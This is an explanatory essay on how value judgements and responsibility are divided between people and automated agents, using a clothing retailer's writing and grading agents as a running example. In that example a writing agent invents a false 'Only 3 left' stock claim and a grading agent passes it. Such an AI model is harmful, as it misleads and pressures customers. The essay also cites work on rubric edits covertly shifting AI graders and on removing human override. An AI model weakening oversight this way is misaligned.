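# Dividing responsibility for value judgements between people and automated agents

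## Value judgements, delegation and kinds of responsibility

A value judgement is a judgement that something is good, bad, better, acceptable or required, where the facts alone do not settle it. Organisations make such judgements constantly, as when an editor decides that an article is good enough to print or a shop decides that a slogan suits it. Many now hand part of this work to automated agents, software systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person deciding each step. Ethics, law, management and computer science all concern whether a value judgement can be delegated to such an agent and who must then answer for it.

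Suppose an online clothing retailer uses one agent to write advertisements and product pages and a second to grade them before they are published. Both agents work under two standards. A standard is any criterion, written down or just followed in practice, by which someone judges work. The brand standard is that the retailer's writing should be "warm, never pushy". The quality definition is a set of conditions for calling a page "ready to publish". The brand manager wrote the first and the head of the online shop wrote the second. They *set* these standards by deciding the criteria, the weight of each part and the pass mark. Whoever then decides whether a particular advertisement meets the criteria *applies* a standard.

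The writing agent writes this advertisement for a winter coat: "Only 3 left! Don't be the one who misses out! Order tonight!" The agent made up the number, and the warehouse holds four hundred of the coats. The grading agent passes the advertisement, and it goes live.

### Descriptive, thick and thin terms

Someone might say that a coat advertisement contains three exclamation marks, that it is bad, or that it is pushy. The first remark is descriptive because it reports a feature of the text without evaluating it. "Bad" evaluates the advertisement but conveys almost nothing about what it is like, and philosophers call such terms thin. "Pushy" both describes and evaluates. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick" in 1985, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* defines a thick concept as a specific evaluative concept that is also substantially descriptive.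 Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, sorted the outputs of image-recognition software in the same way. "Man" and "black bag" are descriptive labels, "suspicious" is thick, and "bad" is thin.

Williams held that thick concepts are guided by the world and also guide action. The facts limit what can be called pushy, so a line that gives only a coat's price and material cannot be pushy, however much a reader dislikes it. Calling a line pushy also normally gives someone a reason to rewrite it.

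Two people in the marketing department can agree on every count of words and punctuation and still disagree about whether the advertisement is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* states the general claim, which goes back to David Hume, that any non-trivial valid argument for an evaluative conclusion must have evaluative content in its premises. Philippa Foot challenged this claim in 1958 with the word "rude". She argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that the remark is rude, and that an evaluation therefore follows from a description.

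The common reply, modelled on one by R. M. Hare, is that a speaker can accept the facts behind a word but reject the values it carries. A person can grant that something is an overt sexual display and still refuse to condemn it as lewd. Similarly, a market trader who admires hard selling can grant that the coat advertisement hurries readers and plays on their fear of missing out, and see nothing wrong with that. Foot's side answers that refusing to use a word does not make it false, just as disliking the word "prune" does not stop a dried plum from being one. Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Whichever side is right, the trader and the brand manager will not resolve their disagreement by counting features of the text, such as exclamation marks.

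John McDowell thought that an outsider with no feeling for why shoppers resent pressure could not pick out, among new advertisements, exactly those the brand manager would call "pushy". If the word were a plain description with a mark of disapproval attached, the outsider could do this by learning the description alone. Williams agreed, adding that even an anthropologist has to grasp the evaluative point of a term imaginatively before predicting how the locals will use it. If they are right, no purely descriptive checklist will match the brand manager's use of "pushy" in every new case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument counts only against views on which some descriptive concept covers exactly the same cases as the thick one. A philosopher can still split "pushy" into a descriptive and an evaluative part, so long as the evaluative part helps to fix which cases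 count.

Both of the retailer's standards are thick in this sense. "On brand" gets its content from "warm" and "pushy", which are already thick. The brand manager uses the phrase to mean that the text has a certain character and that this character is right for the company. The phrase can also be purely descriptive, meaning "resembles what the company published before", but then a retailer that had published pushy advertisements for ten years would have to count the coat advertisement as on brand.

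"Ready to publish" is a less obvious case. A script can check the descriptive parts, such as whether the price matches the till, the photograph loads and the page lists every size. But a page can pass all those checks and still be muddled or dull, and someone who calls it ready is also judging it good enough to show customers. The phrase works rather like "a good knife", which evaluates a thing in a described respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is controversial whether terms of that sort behave exactly like "cruel" or "kind". Here, "thick" means only that a term combines description with evaluation, as these terms do.

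### Delegation, and the ability and power to decide

Delegating means giving another party the power to decide while keeping the authority to instruct, check and revoke. Before the retailer had agents, its brand manager delegated to a copywriter. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises Peter Drucker's classic account of delegation in a company, in which the manager specifies goals and constraints beforehand, stays out of the work while it is being done, and assesses the result afterwards.

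Economists study the same arrangement as a relation between a principal, who delegates, and an agent, who acts and may have interests of their own. For example, a copywriter on commission has a motive to write pushier copy than the brand manager wants. To guard against this, the principal can spell out what the agent may do, require reports, and impose constraints that make departures detectable.

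Delegation between people also relies on unwritten understanding. The copywriter learns what "warm" means in this company from corrected drafts and overheard complaints, and the brand manager can ask whether the copywriter sees why warmth matters and judge the answer. Baum and colleagues argue that none of these channels is reliably available with an AI agent. They say the wider reasons behind a task have to be explicit in advance, in a form that the agent can follow and the principal can later inspect. Their worry is that the agent's dispositions have drifted from what the principal intended, rather than the economists' worry about rival interests.

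In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list features that affect how hard a task is to delegate, including how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. Another is subjectivity, or how much success depends on preference. They expect that highly subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, will typically require a person to specify the values and give repeated feedback.

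They also define delegation more broadly than above, as involving a transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority. But Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, regard talk of transferring moral responsibility to software as illegitimate, and as a possible way for people to avoid their own. The narrower definition covers only the transfer of the power to decide, so it leaves open whether responsibility can be transferred to a machine.

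That power can have precise limits. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a scheme in which an owner might authorise an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then lapses, and the owner remains the accountable party throughout. The retailer could let its writing agent publish product pages for items under £50 until the end of January, but require a person to approve every advertisement.

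The power to make a decision is different from the ability to make it well. The philosopher James Moor (1979) drew this distinction in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replying to people who said that computers never make decisions and that humans merely use computers to make them. He argued that they had confused the two. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president is still a decision maker. Moor thought that the same could be true of a computer, and that delegating the power to decide is delegating control.

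An automated agent can have the ability or the power without having both. Suppose the grading agent's verdicts match the brand manager's on nearly every advertisement, but the system only displays them beside a button that the brand manager presses. The agent has the ability but not the power. Now suppose that an engineer connects an untested grading agent directly to the website, so that whatever it passes goes live. This agent has the power, but nobody knows whether it has the ability. More testing would provide evidence of its ability but would not change its power, which depends on what the retailer authorises. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes the same separation in its formal definitions, where the mandate fixes which behaviours the principal allows, independently of the agent's own policy for choosing what to do.

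### Five senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible for the coat advertisement?" can mean several things, and writers on AI use the terms for them inconsistently. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) calls accountability "conceptually unsettled", and Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, notes that people who use the word in different senses often talk past each other. Five senses matter for the retailer.

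*Causal responsibility* is the most general kind. Porter and colleagues, who take their scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. It need not be a person, or the only or main cause. The writing agent's invented number, the grading agent's pass and the retailer's decision to let advertisements go out unread are all causally responsible for the coat advertisement reaching customers.

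*Moral responsibility* makes blame or praise appropriate, and it requires more than causation. Porter and colleagues require that the party could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the party fell short of a duty or a general standard of care. The brand manager is morally responsible for the coat advertisement if she knew the agent tended to invent stock figures and let it publish anyway.

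They exclude software from this sense because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Moor had likewise held that computers are causally responsible for their decisions, but not legally or morally responsible. Philosophers disagree about the basis for such conditions. Some think that facts about a person's control and knowledge come first and determine whether others may blame them, as Oimann and Tollon (2025) explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*. Others follow Peter Strawson in thinking that the practice of blaming and resenting comes first, and that being responsible means being a fitting target of it. The difference matters most for a responsibility gap, a case in which blame or an answer seems due but no one is a fitting target for the demand.

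*Answerability* means that others can rightly ask a party for reasons. A party can be answerable without being at fault. Baum and colleagues defend a strict form of answerability, in which someone who deploys an agent owes an explanation for what it does because they had an earlier chance to take precautions, whether or not they used that chance badly. The brand manager is answerable for the coat advertisement if a customer can rightly ask her why the shop lets software make claims about stock, even if she took every reasonable care.

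*Accountability* is answerability to a body that can demand reasons and impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) gives the standard analysis, developed for the institutions of the European Union. An actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He also denies that transparency is enough, so a public log of everything the retailer's agents wrote would not make anyone accountable unless a particular body had the standing to question them about it. The brand manager is accountable for the coat advertisement if the retailer's board can call her in, question her about it and take away her advertising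 budget.

A party can be accountable to one forum and not to another. Lechterman cites a finding that the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. The retailer's marketing department might likewise answer questions from a board every month but give a shopper who bought a coat in a hurry no way to question it.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. In common-law countries, claimants usually rely on negligence. They must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Liability can also arise without fault by whoever pays, as in strict product liability and vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong. The retailer is liable for the coat advertisement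 if the law obliges it to refund misled customers or pay a fine, even if nobody in the company deserves blame.

The senses overlap but remain distinct. Porter and colleagues hold that causing an outcome is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility and for liability. Vicarious liability complicates this, because the employer is liable for what the employee caused. They also use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame, with no forum involved, which can mislead because it differs from the usage above. Writers also disagree about whether software can be accountable. Lechterman reports that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. That would not be enough under Bovens's definition, which also requires the actor to explain and justify its conduct.

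*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) separates the power to authorise an action from all of these relations, and examines for each one who owes an account to whom, for which conduct and with what consequences. At the retailer, the engineer who connected the grading agent to the website may have given it the power to publish, while the board holds the brand manager accountable for what the agent publishes.

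### An old question and its present scale

*On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1972), discusses computer systems, mainly military ones, that teams of programmers had patched together over many years. By the time such a system came into use, most of its programmers had left and no one person understood it. Weizenbaum argued that decisions therefore rested on rules and criteria that nobody knew explicitly, and that nobody could safely change the rules. Policy makers still believed they were making policy, but in fact "responsibility has altogether evaporated".

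Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, went further and held that people ought not to give some tasks to computers, however well computers might perform them. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, describes its central distinction as between deciding, which is computation and can be programmed, and choosing, which is the product of judgement. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan reduced the book to a short argument that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, that computers can never fully understand human problems, and that it is therefore wrong to have computers deal with human affairs. Buchanan doubted that the first premise was easy to apply, since it is desirable to treat people as anonymous in voting, for instance. He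 accepted that managers had handed some of their responsibility to technology, and he wanted programs to give managers enough information to accept responsibility for the programs' output.

Three years later, Moor replied to Weizenbaum that how well a computer makes decisions is an empirical question, and that computers should be barred in principle only from decisions about our basic goals and values. But like Weizenbaum, he saw the danger as one of responsibility. He argued that people have a continuing duty to ask how competent a computer is and why it should decide instead of a person, and he expected economic pressure to discourage them from asking.

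That pressure now reaches ordinary commercial work. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes a progressive transfer of decision authority from people to artificial agents in supply chains, and recent writers treat such authority as a matter of degree. Much of the difficulty is volume. If the retailer's writing agent produces 2,000 product pages a day and a person needs two minutes to read each, checking them all takes about 67 hours, a full day's work for more than eight people. Baum and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. Approving every action would remove the reason for having the agent, while looking only at overall patterns is too coarse to catch what the researcher cares about. If a grading agent replaces the people checking the product pages, it also takes over the judgement of whether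 each page is good enough.

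## Whether setting a standard can be separated from applying it

The most common proposal for dividing value judgements is that people set the standards and agents apply them. At the retailer, the brand manager would write the brand standard and the grading agent would apply it to each advertisement. People would keep control of the values, and agents would do the reading that people don't have time for. But this only works if an agent can apply a standard without also deciding part of what the standard is.

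### Moor's three maxims and his limit

Moor reached his version of the proposal by rejecting three simpler rules, which he called "dubious maxims". One was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make themselves. He agreed that life would be worse if a computer decided which shoe a person should put on first, however well it chose. But people might also want to keep some medical decisions that a computer could make far better, and he thought there was a powerful moral argument for handing those over if doing so would save many lives.

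Another maxim was that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. His counterexamples were some kinds of factory work and long space journeys, which can be so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that sparing people from them would be worth somewhat worse decisions. Reading 2,000 product pages a day might well be another example.

He thought the most reasonable maxim was that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. But he then imagined that computers drive cars with far fewer deaths and injuries than people do, and that the accident rate soars whenever people take over. He argued that there would then be a persuasive argument for removing the override. The retailer would face a mild version of this problem if staff overrode the grading agent mostly just before a deadline, to push through advertisements it had rightly rejected.

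Moor accepted that every maxim reflected an important consideration, but he rejected the maxims as general rules because breaking them can sometimes have far better consequences. In their place he proposed an instrumental test of whether using a computer to make decisions in a particular situation would better promote our values and achieve our goals. Applying this test requires evidence about the computer's competence and the consequences of letting it decide.

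Because the test needs some values to measure the results by, he set one absolute limit, which was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or our priorities among them. His examples of basic values were promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth and understanding. By definition, there are no further goals to evaluate these against, so nobody could apply the instrumental test to a computer that chose them. He wanted to rule out, for example, a computer that decided to promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people. He thought the ban would leave computers with plenty to do, because people rarely change their basic values.

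If "priority" covers only broad rankings, such as putting life above profit, the ban leaves the grading agent free to do its work. But an advertisement can be both lively and slightly pushy, and whoever grades it has to decide how much pressure on shoppers is acceptable for the sake of sales. It is unclear whether this decision sets a priority among values or only applies priorities people have already set. His remark that people rarely change their values also seems truer of the list of values than of their weights, which companies often revise.

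### Robbins's restriction to descriptions

Robbins would give machines a much smaller role. He argued in 2020 that people keep meaningful control over machines, especially opaque ones, only if the machines are limited to descriptive outputs. A surveillance system could label someone "loitering" and "solitary", which a person can verify if necessary, and a person would then decide whether the behaviour is suspicious. Robbins holds that evaluative terms also express how the world ought to be, so a machine that applies them decides which facts justify the evaluation as well as whether it fits the particular case. In his example, residents of a white neighbourhood keep calling the police about a "suspicious" person. If the only reason for the label is that the person is black, the label causes unjustified harm, and he wants those who used it to answer for it. If a machine had chosen the grounds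 for the label, it would be much harder to find a person responsible for that choice.

In *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins (2021) offered the restriction as a hypothesis about evaluations with morally significant consequences, such as detaining or shooting a suspected terrorist. In a later article, *What machines shouldn’t do*, he applied it to evaluative outputs in general. He argued there that nobody can measure how effective an evaluating machine is, that machines lack the moral agency to evaluate, and that evaluating would put them in a position to change our values.

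Under this restriction, the retailer's grading agent could report that the coat advertisement claims three coats are left, that the warehouse holds four hundred, and that the text tells the reader to order tonight. The brand manager would decide whether the advertisement was pushy. This would probably have stopped the advertisement, because the false stock figure is a matter of fact that anyone reading the report would have seen.

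It has two weaknesses. An advertisement has countless features, and the agent reports the urgent wording rather than the number of vowels because someone thinks urgency is relevant to whether an advertisement is pushy. People could choose the list of features in advance, which would be consistent with what Robbins wants. But if McDowell is right that no descriptive checklist matches "pushy" in every new case, the brand manager cannot rely on the report and has to read the advertisement too. Even "loitering" is a doubtful example of a pure description, since it usually suggests the person has no good reason to be there.

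The other weakness is the workload, since a person would have to make every evaluation. A retailer could follow the rule for a national television campaign, but hardly for 2,000 product pages a day.

Still, his worry about values changing applies however the retailer divides the work. Suppose staff see only the advertisements that the grading agent passes, and new copywriters learn the house style from them. After a year or two, "pushy" might mean roughly "whatever the grading agent rejects", without anyone deciding that it should.

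### Johnson's objection and the pass mark

Robbins thinks that people should draw the line more strictly, but the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson doubts that they can maintain it. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) argues that people cannot keep computers from choosing human values and goals, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined in computer decision making. If she is right, a company that thinks it has delegated only the application of its values is also letting computers choose values.

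The pass mark is a good test case because it looks like the most technical part of a standard. Suppose the grading agent estimates the probability *p* that a product page is good, and the retailer must release or withhold the page. Releasing a bad page causes a loss of L_bad, withholding a good page causes a loss of L_good, and correct decisions cause no loss.

If the retailer releases the page, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that it is bad, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × L_bad. If the retailer withholds the page, the expected loss is *p* × L_good. Releasing it is the better choice when

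(1 − *p*) × L_bad < *p* × L_good,

which rearranges to

*p* > L_bad / (L_bad + L_good).

If releasing a bad page is nine times as bad as withholding a good one, the pass mark is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. If the agent estimates *p* at 0.8 for a page and the losses are 9 and 1, releasing the page has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and withholding it has an expected loss of 0.8, so the retailer should withhold it. With equal losses of 1, the same page with the same estimate has an expected loss of 0.2 if released and 0.8 if withheld, so the retailer should release it.

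The retailer's records can help estimate *p*, for instance by showing how often the brand manager approved pages that the agent had scored at 0.8. They can also help estimate parts of the losses, such as the cost of refunds or the sales lost while a page waits. But L_bad also includes the wrong done to a shopper who bought a coat in a hurry because of a false stock figure, and no sales record shows how much that should count against a day's lost sales. A misleading page mostly harms customers, while a delayed page mostly harms the retailer, so the ratio reflects how much the company cares about its customers compared with itself.

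The system will use some ratio whether or not anyone chooses one. If the head of the online shop never states it and an engineer leaves the cut-off at 0.5, the agent will treat a misleading page and a delayed page as equally bad, though perhaps nobody at the company thinks they are. This supports Johnson's view that values are part of the decision even when people think they have delegated something purely technical. Having the head of the shop state the ratio partly fixes this. The agent then only has to estimate *p* and compare it with the cut-off, so Moor's limit seems workable for this part of the standard.

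The remedy is only partial because one ratio does not suit every page. A page that gives the wrong fire-safety information for children's nightwear is much worse than a dull page about socks. If the ratio for nightwear is 99 to 1, the pass mark is 0.99. The head of the shop can set separate ratios for the categories she thinks of, but if she has not said whether a dressing gown counts as nightwear, the agent's classification determines which pass mark applies. Estimating *p* also involves value judgements, because *p* is the probability that the page is good, and a good page is, among other things, warm and not pushy. Someone who disagreed with the brand manager about pushiness would estimate *p* differently.

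### Whose attitude to risk an agent should carry

The formula also assumes that the right choice is the one with the lowest expected loss, no matter how widely the possible results are spread. The philosopher Johanna Thoma questions this kind of assumption in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. She explains that designers usually give an agent an objective function, which scores outcomes by how well they meet the agent's goals, and then program or train the agent to maximise the expected score. This makes the agent risk neutral about the score.

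People are often cautious about risk. Someone might prefer a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, can explain this if the first £100 is worth more to the person than the next £200. But Thoma considers people who are cautious even when every unit of a good is equally valuable to them. The usual approach to designing agents rules out such caution, but she argues that it is not always irrational or immoral.

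In one of her examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. A risk-neutral agent always chooses the gamble, because it saves 1.5 people on average. The agent would still choose it if the chance of saving three fell to 34%, since the average would be 1.02. She thinks that many people would choose to save one person for certain, and that they wouldn't be wrong to do so.

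Her other example is a self-driving car approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes leads to fewer expected deaths (0.002 rather than 0.003), but she thinks many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people.

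The answer looks different to someone who decides many such cases at once. Over 100 independent rescues, always choosing the certain option saves 100 people, while always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Over 100,000 independent cases on the road, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. It would seem unreasonable for a designer or regulator to choose the cautious policy.

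The moral proxy problem, as Thoma calls it, is the question of whom an artificial agent acts on behalf of. It could be acting for an individual user, who would otherwise have made a single choice, or for a designer or regulator, who controls thousands of choices. Because the two can reasonably want different things, the agent's designers have to decide whose attitude to risk it should have.

The retailer might face the same choice. Suppose each of its buyers used to commission the page for one coat design. A plain page is certain to sell 100 coats, while a bold page has an even chance of selling 300 or none. A buyer whose results for the year depend on that design could reasonably prefer the plain page. The head of the shop, with 100 such designs, can expect to sell 15,000 coats with bold pages and 10,000 with plain ones, and would almost never sell fewer by choosing bold pages.

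However, this depends on the results being independent, as they are in Thoma's examples. The retailer's pages all come from one writing agent, so if shoppers get tired of its bold style, many pages will fail together, and having 100 of them will not protect the retailer. The argument for risk neutrality is therefore weaker than the calculation suggests when a company uses one agent everywhere.

Thoma finds serious drawbacks to both options. Following individual users respects reasonable disagreement about risk, and users often see the harm and have to live with it, but the overall results will almost certainly be worse. Following designers or regulators improves the overall results, but it gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make, and leads to some decisions that those individuals would reject even after careful thought. She also thinks this conflict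 makes it harder to say that users and designers share responsibility. It seems unfair to blame users for a choice that makes sense only over thousands of cases, or to blame designers for bad overall results caused by the caution users wanted.

The retailer's phrase "ready to publish" also leaves out an attitude to risk. The agent needs one to choose between a plain page and a bold page, and if nobody specifies it, the usual design methods will make the agent risk neutral.

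### How applying a standard changes it

Perhaps the brand manager and the head of the shop could do all of this in advance by listing the criteria, stating the ratio of losses and saying how cautious to be. The agent would then only have to follow their instructions. The main evidence against this comes from observing people's attempts to write standards for the output of language models.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a program that helps developers check the output of language models. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, add to or delete. The model then writes several possible checks for each criterion while the user grades some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those grades. Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried it for up to 40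 minutes each, thinking aloud. They checked how well a model had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets.

The researchers found that participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but also worked out their criteria by grading. The researchers called this "criteria drift", and it took two forms. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had a rule that everything the model extracted should be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output that broke it. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

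Another participant already had a rule against hashtags, but had to rethink it when some outputs kept the hashtag symbol and others gave just the name, such as "Nike" for "#Nike". The rule did not settle whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Two people had both banned hashtags, but one did not want Nike extracted at all, while the other only wanted the symbol removed. EvalGen gave them the same code, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second.

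In the hashtag case, the participant noticed a gap in the standard and began to think it through. Relaxing the rule about proper nouns is closer to what worries Robbins, because the participants lowered their standard to fit the model's output. They may have been right to do so, if the original rule was too strict. But a brand manager who reads hundreds of slightly pushy advertisements could relax "never pushy" to "rarely pushy" in the same way and see the change as a clarification.

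The study was small, and its participants were all experienced developers who spent less than an hour on one unfamiliar task. They might have settled on fixed criteria with more time, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria changed in response to particular outputs and new outputs could always change them again. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they mark, and to courts facing new questions in new cases. The models in the study are long out of date, but this matters little because the finding is about how people form criteria. Better models will make different mistakes, and people will still first encounter some of them while grading.

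Drift also affects automated graders, so writing a standard down does not ensure that a company's grader will follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a model on 1,000 medical conversations by reversing the meaning of the grading criterion and leaving the response unchanged. A grader that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. The tested model did so in only 16.8% of cases for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by LLaMA. A small language model had written the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. Even so, the grader often seems to have relied on its own idea of a good answer.

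Details that should make no difference can also affect the result. In an experiment reported in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), researchers reversed the numbers on a grading scale but kept each level's description. After they converted the scores back, they found that the change had affected every model they tested, some much more than others. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes earlier work in which a classifier predicted a grader's verdicts well above chance from the wording of the criterion, without seeing the response.

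Even when graders follow the words, they may place the pass mark differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that automated graders read levels with absolute wording, such as "Entirely accurate", differently from human raters. On one set of answers, one grader gave the top mark for factual accuracy to 70 of the 117 it rated, compared with 50 of 120 in the human labels. Another grader seldom used that mark. The researchers did not test whether different wording would have helped. If the retailer's definition required pages to be "entirely accurate", replacing one of these graders with the other could change how many pages went live, even though nobody had edited the definition.

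Editing the definition has its own risks. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that changes to a grading rubric could systematically shift a model's preferences on other material, even when the model still agreed with reference judgements on a benchmark. The retailer might test a reworded brand standard on old coat advertisements, find no difference, and miss a change in how the agent grades those for children's clothes.

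When the share of pages that pass falls, it can also be hard to tell whether the writing got worse or the grading became stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem by deliberately changing the grader, either by substituting a smaller model or by giving the same model harsher instructions. The harsher instructions imitate what happens when someone updates the scoring policy without telling anyone.

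### Clearer rules and rules that machines write

Some of this instability is a technical fault that engineers can reduce. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a method that turns a rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusts the overall distribution of scores. The results were generally stable when the researchers paraphrased the rubric or reversed the order of its criteria. So the retailer's verdicts need not change whenever someone rewrites a sentence. But a fixed specification keeps whatever interpretation went into it, including a bad one, so a person still has to check that it matches what the brand manager meant.

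Agreement between several graders is not enough to show that. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that after rubrics were clarified without any human judgements, automated graders agreed more with each other but no more with people. Ten copies of the retailer's grading agent could likewise adopt the same clear definition of "pushy" and all differ from the brand manager.

If machines also write the criteria, they are setting the standard in the ordinary sense. In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, using criteria that people had chosen, with an earlier system that chose its criteria without human input. Both systems evaluated descriptions that a language model had written for 100 Amazon products, which were very close to the retailer's material. EvalGen used four checks and caught 73% of the descriptions that the researchers considered bad, while the automatic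 system used nine checks and caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On a set of medical transcripts, the two systems caught the same share of bad outputs, but EvalGen used fewer checks. The systems also selected their checks differently, so the human criteria may not explain the whole difference.

The test also shows how easily a standard can include a value judgement that looks like a technical requirement. The researchers counted a product description as bad if it mentioned negative reviews, because this could hurt sales. A retailer that wanted shoppers to know about a coat's faults would have given some of the same descriptions the opposite grade.

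More recent systems revise their criteria repeatedly. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), automatic revision made rubrics better at predicting which response was preferred. The improvement largely levelled off after the early rounds, but the number of criteria kept growing. At the retailer, pages could have to meet more and more conditions that did not help separate good pages from bad ones.

*EvoLM* (2026) trains a model together with the rubrics that judge it. In one version, the share of criteria that checked for correctness fell from 26% to about 10% during training. The paper treats the changes in the rubrics as an improvement, and this may be right for training, because if a model already gets most facts right, checking them does less to separate its better answers from its worse ones. But nobody decided that correctness should matter less. If the retailer's criteria changed in the same way,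 the grading agent would give less attention to stock figures, which is how the coat advertisement got through.

### What remains of the distinction

The evidence counts against the simple proposal that people finish the standard and machines then apply it without adding anything. Robbins's alternative is too expensive for most routine work and depends on pure descriptions, which may not exist. The distinction between setting and applying a standard is still worth keeping, because the brand manager does something different when she writes "never pushy" from what the agent does when it decides that one sock advertisement fails that standard.

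Law has long had a similar problem. Courts have to interpret the statutes that legislatures write as well as apply them, but people still have good reason to distinguish courts from legislatures. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the American legal system has ways of dealing with ambiguity both when officials write rules and when judges apply them, and that current methods for aligning AI systems have neither. The paper tests an equivalent of each. The first repeatedly rewrites rules to make them less ambiguous, and the second gives a model instructions based on the principles that judges use to interpret statutes. Both showed some promise in narrowing the model's discretion, though neither removed it.

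Setting a standard and applying it are therefore best seen as differing in degree. A choice is closer to setting a standard if it governs many later cases and the existing wording does little to determine it. Suppose the writing agent produces another advertisement with the words "Only 3 left", and this time there really are three coats left. Some shoppers would find that helpful and others would feel hurried, and the wording "warm, never pushy" does not determine which of them is right. By passing this one advertisement, the grading agent would fill a small gap in the standard, but if it then passed every true stock notice for the same reason, it would create a new policy for the retailer.

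Moor's limit can therefore still work as a limit on the power to change a standard. The agent may interpret the standard to decide the case in front of it, but its interpretation should not bind later cases until a person with authority over the standard has adopted it. For example, the agent may well be able to propose a good rule about stock notices, but the brand manager decides whether to adopt it.

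She can only use that power if she hears about the cases that matter, so the agent needs a rule for referring them to her. The pass-mark formula gives part of one. Let *c* be the cost of asking a person, measured on the same scale as the losses, and assume that the person will decide correctly. Asking is worthwhile when *c* is less than the expected loss from releasing the page and also less than the expected loss from withholding it. This is true when

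c / L_good < *p* < 1 − c / L_bad.

With losses of 9 and 1 and a cost of 0.45, the agent should release pages that score above 0.95, withhold those that score below 0.45 and refer everything in between. A page that scores 0.92, which would have passed under the original mark of 0.9, now goes to a person. People still have to choose the ratio of losses, and now they also have to decide what their time is worth.

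The formula only catches cases where the agent is uncertain. Stock notices are common in online shops, so the agent might give the advertisement for the last three coats a score of 0.99 and release it. Another rule could require the agent to refer any kind of case the brand manager has never ruled on, whatever the score, but the agent would have to recognise that the case was new. Shankar's participants did not know which kinds of fault they cared about until they saw them, so the brand manager should regularly read a random sample of the pages the agent was confident about, including some it rejected.

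## Whether an automated agent can judge well without a right answer to check against

The brand manager will disagree with the grading agent about some of the pages in her random sample. Someone can settle a disagreement about how many coats the warehouse holds by counting them, but nobody can look up whether a page is pushy, so it is hard to say what would show that either the agent or the manager judges well.

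### Clear and fuzzy standards

Moor thought the evidence we need that an agent judges well depends on the kind of standard. Under a clear standard, anyone can classify each decision, or each series of decisions, as correct or incorrect, as with a bet on a horse, which either wins or doesn't. Under a fuzzy standard, at least some decisions are hard to classify, such as the choice of a career. Many decisions fall in between, including whether a page is "ready to publish", which depends on both correct prices and lively writing.

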